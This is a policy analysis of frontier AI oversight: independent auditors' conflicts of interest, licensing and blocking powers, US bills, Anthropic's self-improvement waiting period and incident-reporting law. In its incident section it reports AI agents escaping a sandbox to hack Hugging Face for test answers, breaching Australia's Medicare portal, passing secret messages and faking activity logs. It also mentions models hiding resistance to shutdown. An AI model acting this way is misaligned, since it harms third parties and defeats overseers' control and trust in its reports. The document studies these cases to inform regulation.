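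On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted, "We redacted a lot," in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drove the acceleration would help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. A government regulator with access to the full report could check the evidence without publishing it.

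### Access, money and personal ties

Companies' strongest hold over assessors is their control of access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. But in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the contract lets an evaluator publish freely, it may hold back a harsh judgement for fear of not being invited again.

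Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company should not approve the members of an assessment team or choose whom they interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published agreements support much of the article's criticism.

Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies vary. METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also needs for its own research. To thezvi, Goodfire's work looks more like a contract to help OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

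Critics also point to funding and family ties between assessors and laboratories. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister. These ties don't show that anyone softened a finding, and METR has published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, assessors should declare their funders and close relationships in every report, so that readers don't have to discover them.

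Working inside a company also creates new ties. Chiodo worries that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will become reluctant to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators would reduce this danger, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

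### Financial auditing before and after Sarbanes–Oxley

American financial auditors faced similar conflicts and largely regulated themselves until 2002. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting and other work for the company. Andersen risked losing both fees if it objected to Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after revelations that it had hidden large debts.

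Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors, and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The partner in charge must rotate off after five years. A member of the audit team generally has to wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client. A committee of independent directors, rather than management, now hires the auditor, though the audited company still pays.

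Corrections to company accounts became less common after the mid-2000s, but other rules also changed, so the act can't be credited with the whole decline. Still, in 46% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board selects many audits because they are risky, so the overall rate is probably lower. At KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, partly through people the firm had hired from the board. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

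Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. The KPMG case suggests that these periods should also cover the overseer's staff.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested pooled fees and assignment by a regulator, which Sarbanes–Oxley did not. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment combined several reforms, so it can't show how much each one helped. Pollution is also much easier to recheck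 than a safety case.

For AI, covered developers could pay a levy into a fund, and a regulator could choose the auditors and pay them from it. Companies would object that they had no say over who saw their secrets. The regulator could let them challenge an auditor over a specific conflict of interest or security weakness, but not request a different one without such a reason. The security concern is real. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

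Liability would give auditors another reason to be careful. Investors can sue a financial auditor over a misleading opinion, but a small nonprofit that audits AI companies could not pay for a billion-dollar accident and might refuse to do audits. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. A law could combine this protection with heavy penalties for auditors who knowingly mislead.

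### How many auditors there are and how fast they work

No one accredits frontier AI auditors, so there is no official count of qualified organisations. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI have named six for their current programmes, the five in the table plus Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. METR works at both companies, so any weakness in its methods could affect both. The companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. That would protect secrets and bring in different evaluators, but it would also require more of them.

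Narrow assessments don't require many people. Apollo's team of six will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI. Assessing all twelve developers in METR's list of published safety policies once a year at that size would take 288 person-months, or 24 full-time staff. At AVERI's lowest estimate for AAL-2, twelve audits would cost $12 million. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

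A broad audit is much harder to staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and AI companies compete for the same experts. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He contrasts the six with large banks' teams of resident examiners, who can also draw on decades of examined practice.

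The assessments are slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR spent 11 weeks on its study of Anthropic's speed. It published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and the first release of GPT-6 Astra came ten weeks later. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. By the time Apollo finishes its four months at OpenAI, the company may have replaced some of the models Apollo studied.

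Brundage and colleagues would address this by having findings expire when a model or its tools change. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change quickly, and auditors would return after a major release or incident. AI can also speed up the analysis, but it isn't yet reliable enough to work alone. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong. Auditors still need time to check such work by hand, and a company can launch the model before they finish unless the law makes the release wait for their findings.

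## Government power to approve, delay or block a model

An auditor who finds that a model is dangerous can delay its release only if the law lets someone act on the finding. The American state laws rely mainly on publication, incident reports and fines. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the power since August 2026 to test a general-purpose model itself and to tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

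### Six powers in order of strength

Government powers over a model range from only requiring its developer to report that it exists to legally forbidding anyone to build it. The table describes how a legislature might design each power.

| Power | Trigger | Who must prove what | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer plans to train, use or release a covered model | The developer shows that its filing is complete and true | A court reviews any fine for not filing |
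| Right to test | The developer files a notification, or the regulator suspects a danger | The regulator needs no proof for routine tests, and grounds for suspicion for extra ones | The developer can object to a tester or ask for secrecy, but not refuse the test |
| Right to block | A test or an incident reveals a serious danger | The regulator shows that the risk is unacceptable | The developer goes to court while the block stays in force |
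| Licence in advance | The developer wants to start a covered activity | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | The developer submits new evidence, then asks a court to review a refusal |
| Mandatory delay | The developer finishes a model well ahead of earlier ones | Nobody has to prove danger; the regulator shows only that the model qualifies | The developer disputes the classification or asks for an exemption |
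| Ban | A model falls within a forbidden class | The legislature judges the whole class too dangerous; the regulator shows that the model belongs to it | The developer disputes the classification or challenges the law itself |

The order is approximate, since a company might prefer a fixed 60-day delay to a licence that may never come. The biggest change is from blocking to licensing, because the burden of proof moves from the government to the developer. In the made-up laboratory trial, 35% of volunteers succeeded with a model's help and 20% without it, a difference that chance could explain. A regulator that had to prove the model was dangerous would probably fail to do so, and the developer could release it. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to run a larger trial before releasing the model.

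The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden of proof. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which works badly for rare disasters. If officials thought there was a 10% chance that a model would help someone kill 1,000 people, they would lose under that standard, even though releasing the model would cause 100 deaths on average. A law could set a lower standard for short orders than for long ones. For example, a regulator might halt a model for 14 days on reasonable suspicion, but need stronger evidence and a judge's approval to extend the order. Appeals would also have to be quick, because a court that took a year would probably be ruling on a model the developer had already replaced.

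### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of licensing often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown the FDA through trials that the drug is safe and effective. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its evidence was insufficient. She didn't have to prove that the drug caused birth defects, which nobody at the agency knew when she first objected.

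In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe approval regulation, in which a company gets a government licence only after a minimum amount of experimentation. This system produces evidence that companies would otherwise have less reason to gather. But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying it would suit frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many organisations are involved in building and using a model.

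The product is hard to define because a model, unlike a drug, keeps changing after approval. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer submit a plan of future changes with the device, then make those changes without a new application. A licence for a frontier model could likewise cover a list of tools and uses, but it would not help with abilities that users discover by themselves.

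AI also has no clinical endpoint, the outcome that a drug trial measures, such as how many patients are alive after two years. Testers cannot run a controlled trial that compares the number of catastrophes with and without a model, so they use substitutes such as simulated cyberattacks. The FDA sometimes accepts substitutes too, such as tumour shrinkage for a cancer drug, but it needs reason to think that they predict a real benefit and can require further trials to confirm it. For AI, nobody has shown which test scores predict a catastrophe. The FDA can also weigh a drug's benefits and side effects for the same patient, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

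The third difference is that a model can be dangerous before anyone applies to sell it, because someone can steal it or it can escape its test environment. Drug regulation once had a similar gap. While Kelsey was reviewing thalidomide, the company gave samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for trials, and 17 children in the United States were born with deformities. Congress tightened the rules on trials in 1962. A company must now send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days before giving a new drug to people, and the FDA can put the trial on hold.

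The 30-day rule would be a useful template for regulating training runs. A developer would file its safety case and could begin after 30 days unless the regulator objected, so it would not have to wait indefinitely for an overworked office. But such an office would also let some dangerous runs begin by default. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation could overcome some of the obstacles. This supports starting with rights to test and block, provided the most dangerous models don't arrive while regulators are still learning.

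### China's filing procedure

China already checks generative AI services before the public can use them. Under rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although the filing is formally a notification, it works as a licence in practice because the company can't launch the service publicly until the regulator accepts the filing.

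The company sends its own assessment, its test questions and a list of blocked keywords to the regulator's provincial office. That office tests the service and passes the application to the national office. Under a technical standard published in February 2024, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the procedure.

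China's procedure mainly aims to control content. The standard covers political material that the government forbids, along with discrimination, breaches of privacy and other harms. The procedure shows that a regulator can examine hundreds of services before release. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) cites an index that put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra in November, so at least by that measure, the procedure hasn't kept Chinese companies far behind.

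The procedure has serious limits as protection against catastrophe. A pass rate of 90% allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and a single useful answer about making a biological weapon could be too many. The rules don't cover training, internal use or services offered only abroad. The regulator publishes the names of accepted services but not their test results, so outsiders can't tell how accurate its decisions are. Another government could copy the procedure without the censorship, but its statute should list the dangers that justify a refusal. Otherwise, officials could use the same power to suppress criticism.

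### The June 2026 suspension

The American government has also blocked models without a specific law for doing so. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

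Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that offers a model online can't easily confirm every user's location and nationality, so a restriction on foreign access may force it to close the service to everyone. Congress designed these controls to keep goods and technology from adversaries, so they contain no test of whether a model is safe for the public. They would also do little to stop American employees from using a dangerous model inside the company.

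The suspension shows that the government can act quickly under existing law. But informal talks produce no published decision, so outsiders cannot check the evidence or learn what the company conceded. The company also has few ways to appeal, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call such action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. A president could use it against a company for political reasons, or lift a justified restriction in return for a favour.

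### The bills in Congress

A statute could set a public standard and a route of appeal. Members of Congress had several proposals in early December 2026 but had not passed any.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main power | Text and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Duty of care; government may block unsafe models | Under negotiation; no text published by mid-September |
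| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Federal testing programme | Introduced in September 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Federal standards, continuous testing and audits | Published on 7 October 2026; principles only |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Audits; emergency orders to suspend a model | Introduced in June 2026; 11 co-sponsors by November |
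| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban on superintelligence; pause in advanced development | Introduced in both houses in September 2026 |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company is taking reasonable steps. The company would then have to show that it had been careful, which is easier than showing that its model is safe. The draft would also override state AI laws, and the negotiators disagreed about who should test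 models.

The published text of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer complies by taking part in the programme, however its model performs in the tests, so the bill gives the government a strong right to test models without requiring a licence to deploy them. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators renewed their push after the summer's AI hacking incidents, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

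Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write the safety standards. According to a committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), government experts might test whether a model can help design nuclear or biological weapons, while private testers might check whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The aide said the enforcement mechanism was still undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties. Until Cantwell settles that, her framework has no standard for blocking a model.

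Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The word "imminent" may make this power hard to use, because a model that could help terrorists build a weapon over two years is dangerous even though the harm is not imminent. An early draft of the act would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

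Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft with an even higher bar. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Such a high bar would protect companies from politically motivated orders, a real danger after the June suspension, but it would also force the regulator to let a model through until disaster was close. Requiring published reasons and a fast appeal would be a better protection.

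Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed lapses and must be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Even if they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump has called warnings of an AI takeover a hoax, so he is likely to veto any strict bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

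### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. The accounts in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* closely match HotAir's, although HotAir is hostile to him.

1. Risk assessment. A developer would have to assess a new frontier model before training and internal use, as well as before release. The assessment would cover the model's alignment, monitoring and security. The developer would publicly disclose serious incidents and give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.
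2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. They would also test how well the company protects its weights and secret methods. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, following a set procedure.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators from the government or a licensed body, with access like an employee's.
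4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. An agency could extend the period, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security work.
5. Pacing the frontier. A qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. It could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but gives no figures for the thresholds.

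The pacing principle resembles the Shanghai laboratory's idea of keeping safety level with capability, with a regulator to enforce it. It is much stronger than Anthropic's draft bill in that it would also let the agency act before a risk became imminent. Amodei's view of state laws is also much stronger than the bill. He argues that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

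Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. In comments reproduced by Common Dreams, he points out that the draft was the only federal bill the company had supported. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports requiring risk assessments but thinks a company could easily game them. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own.

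### How a waiting period would work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Amodei says models can't yet do this but might be able to soon. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which operators push into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction. People could use the wait to study the new model before it began to shape the next one.

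A made-up example shows when the rule would matter. Suppose that a developer needs 180 days to build its next model with the help of its current one. The newest model could speed up the work, but the developer has to wait before using it:

total time = waiting period + (180 − waiting period) / speed-up

| Waiting period | Newest model speeds up work 1.5 times | Newest model speeds up work 10 times |
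|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 125 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 140 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 150 days | 99 days |

A 60-day wait makes the work take only a sixth longer when the newest model is a moderately useful assistant, but four times as long when the model does most of it. The rule therefore has the largest effect when self-improvement is fastest. It limits how often a new model can contribute to its successors, but doesn't guarantee 60 days between models. Once the tenfold model's wait ends, the developer can use it freely, and could build another model with it in 18 days while a newer one is still waiting.

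Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, starting when training ends, for each model that "advances the frontier". According to Mynavi News, the company may still use the model for security and safety research during that time if it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period may grow. Two weeks is enough for some tests, but METR needed 11 weeks to study Anthropic's pace of improvement, which is longer than even a 60-day wait would allow.

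Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Amodei doesn't say in his essay that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of the work that used the model. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Safety work is often hard to distinguish from work that makes a model more useful, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. A law could require the developer to log every internal job that uses a waiting model and let embedded evaluators inspect the log. It could also require an evaluator to approve each safety project under the exemption.

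### Whether anyone can define self-improvement

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, argues that regulators can't pause recursive self-improvement until they define it. He asks whether a coding agent would count if it improved the software that trains a model, or ran experiments and picked the best results. AI companies already use agents for both, with people still in charge. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but there is no obvious percentage at which assistance becomes self-improvement.

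A waiting period partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on identifying the moment when self-improvement begins. It forbids certain uses of a named model for a fixed time. The law would still have to define those uses, and the simplest rule would cover any work on a future frontier model, including writing code, producing training data and grading answers. Such a rule would forbid some harmless help, but only for 60 days. Lorica thinks short delays for safety testing are a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools.

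Developers could still try to avoid the rule by splitting a large improvement into several small ones, none of which made a model "significantly more capable" than the last. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period. A developer could also use a partly trained version before training officially ended, so the waiting period should cover earlier versions that already pass the capability threshold.

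### Whether delay is enough

Other critics think the whole approach is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Waits of that length could allow such acceleration. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds a year in which a new model helped to build the next. A 90-day wait would allow four, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. If each round doubled the speed of research, four rounds would make it 16 times as fast and six rounds 64 times.

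The best reply is that the waiting period is only one of the five measures. An agency could lengthen it when research sped up, and could block a model that failed its tests at the end. But this depends on reliable tests. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They think companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

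Sanders and Casar's bill would stop advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compared the situation to a car speeding towards a cliff, whose driver has to brake, not just slow down. Crowell & Moring lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence: the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when someone tries to shut it down. Existing models arguably meet the first two. METR found that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration in its progress, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover models that are already on sale. If a model had to meet all of them, regulators would need to test for resistance to shutdown, which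 a deceptive model could hide.

The permanent ban therefore needs the same unreliable tests as licensing does. The temporary pause needs far fewer, because it would stop advanced development without first finding that any particular model was dangerous. But an American law can't make other countries stop. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he and Sanders mainly disagree about whether such an agreement is possible; otherwise, they disagree about how safely anyone can build these systems.

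## Incident reports, shutdown, penalties and liability

A regulator can be wrong to approve a model or to let its waiting period run out, so another layer of regulation has to apply while the model is running. This layer has to start before release, because two of the best-known incidents of 2026 involved agents that OpenAI was running internally.

At this stage a developer has to monitor the model, report serious incidents, correct the fault, withdraw the model if correction fails, and eventually retire it. American state laws deal mainly with reporting. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to incidents. It sets no minimum standard for monitoring and gives no agency the European Commission's power to order a correction or withdrawal.

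Neither California's law nor New York's covers the retirement of AI models. A retired model still exists as a file that someone could steal, and Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. A rule could require developers to guard or delete old weights, keep the logs for investigators, and warn customers in time for them to switch.

### What counts as an incident

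SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage);
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

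Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of even the most capable model in the world until somebody got hurt. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same wording. The original act, as published by the New York State Senate, had a broader definition of an incident, which included theft of the weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. The developer had to report such an event if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred.

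The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice adds deadlines, including one for serious cybersecurity breaches.

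| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Start of the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has happened, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | The developer learns that its model was involved |
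| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; same for urgent cases | AI Office |
| Highest fine for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but both states' penalties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

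The reports can be very short. In California and New York, they must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The European code also requires the chain of events, the developer's response and a root cause analysis. Developers must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

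Both states keep the reports confidential. California will publish a yearly summary without company names from January 2027, and New York will start a year later. Confidentiality encourages companies to report candidly and protects details that attackers could use, but customers may never learn which company had an accident.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare cases

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and that they spent the last two and a half days inside its systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion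 without OpenAI's help, according to KQED, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The other case began earlier, on 18 June, but came to light later. An internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails released to the Australian parliament, which show that OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI had sent it. OpenAI said it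 had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

The table applies the three deadlines to both cases, on the assumption that each law was in force and covered the incident.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents inside the system | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August |
| New York deadline (72 hours) | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU deadline for a cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 25 July | 17 August |
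| California deadline (15 days) | 4 August | 27 August |
| OpenAI told others | 21 July, publicly | 10 September, by email to the agency |

Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare breach seems to have triggered a duty under state law. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027. California's was in force, but Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The Medicare breach caused no known injury or large loss.

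Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside the law. Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause excludes behavior that a test was designed to provoke, but this test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably didn't apply. They are less sure that the agents deceived OpenAI, and they doubt most that an attack that did so little damage showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

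They wrote in July, before METR's investigation found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Those findings, which also came out after the California official had given his answer, make the case for deception considerably stronger. The requirement to show increased catastrophic risk remains an obstacle. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether an incident shows such a risk until they have the information a report is supposed to provide.

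European law is the most likely of the three to have applied to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI has signed the code, which lists cyberattacks, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. But OpenAI said an unreleased research model did most of the work, and the act's duties apply to models on the European market. The agent in the Medicare case was also internal, and the victim was outside Europe.

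### What a deadline can and can't fix

The two delays had different causes. OpenAI's was slow detection. It didn't recognise its own agents until a week after the Hugging Face attack had ended and four days after the victim had gone public. It then disclosed the attack within a day, so a shorter deadline would have changed little.

In the Medicare case, 55 days passed before OpenAI knew, according to its records, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of the second delay but none of the first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as saying the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. New York's wording deals with this excuse better than California's, because the reporting period starts once a developer has grounds for a reasonable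 belief that an incident has occurred, even if its investigation isn't finished.

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident gives the developer no reason to look for one. OpenAI has asked California to fill part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Prompt monitoring seems to work. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI could tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours because it had begun to monitor training in real time.

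Searching old records is much more expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips. At that rate, a year of searching would cost more than $180 million. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. A law that required monitoring from the start would be cheaper for developers than one that made them reconstruct events afterwards.

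Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to tell the victim. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A sensible rule would require a developer to notify, within a day or two, any organisation whose systems its agents had entered, even if it had only partial information. The developer would have to contact a named official rather than a general inbox. Breaches of foreign governments' systems would also need a channel between states, such as the one the United States and China announced in September.

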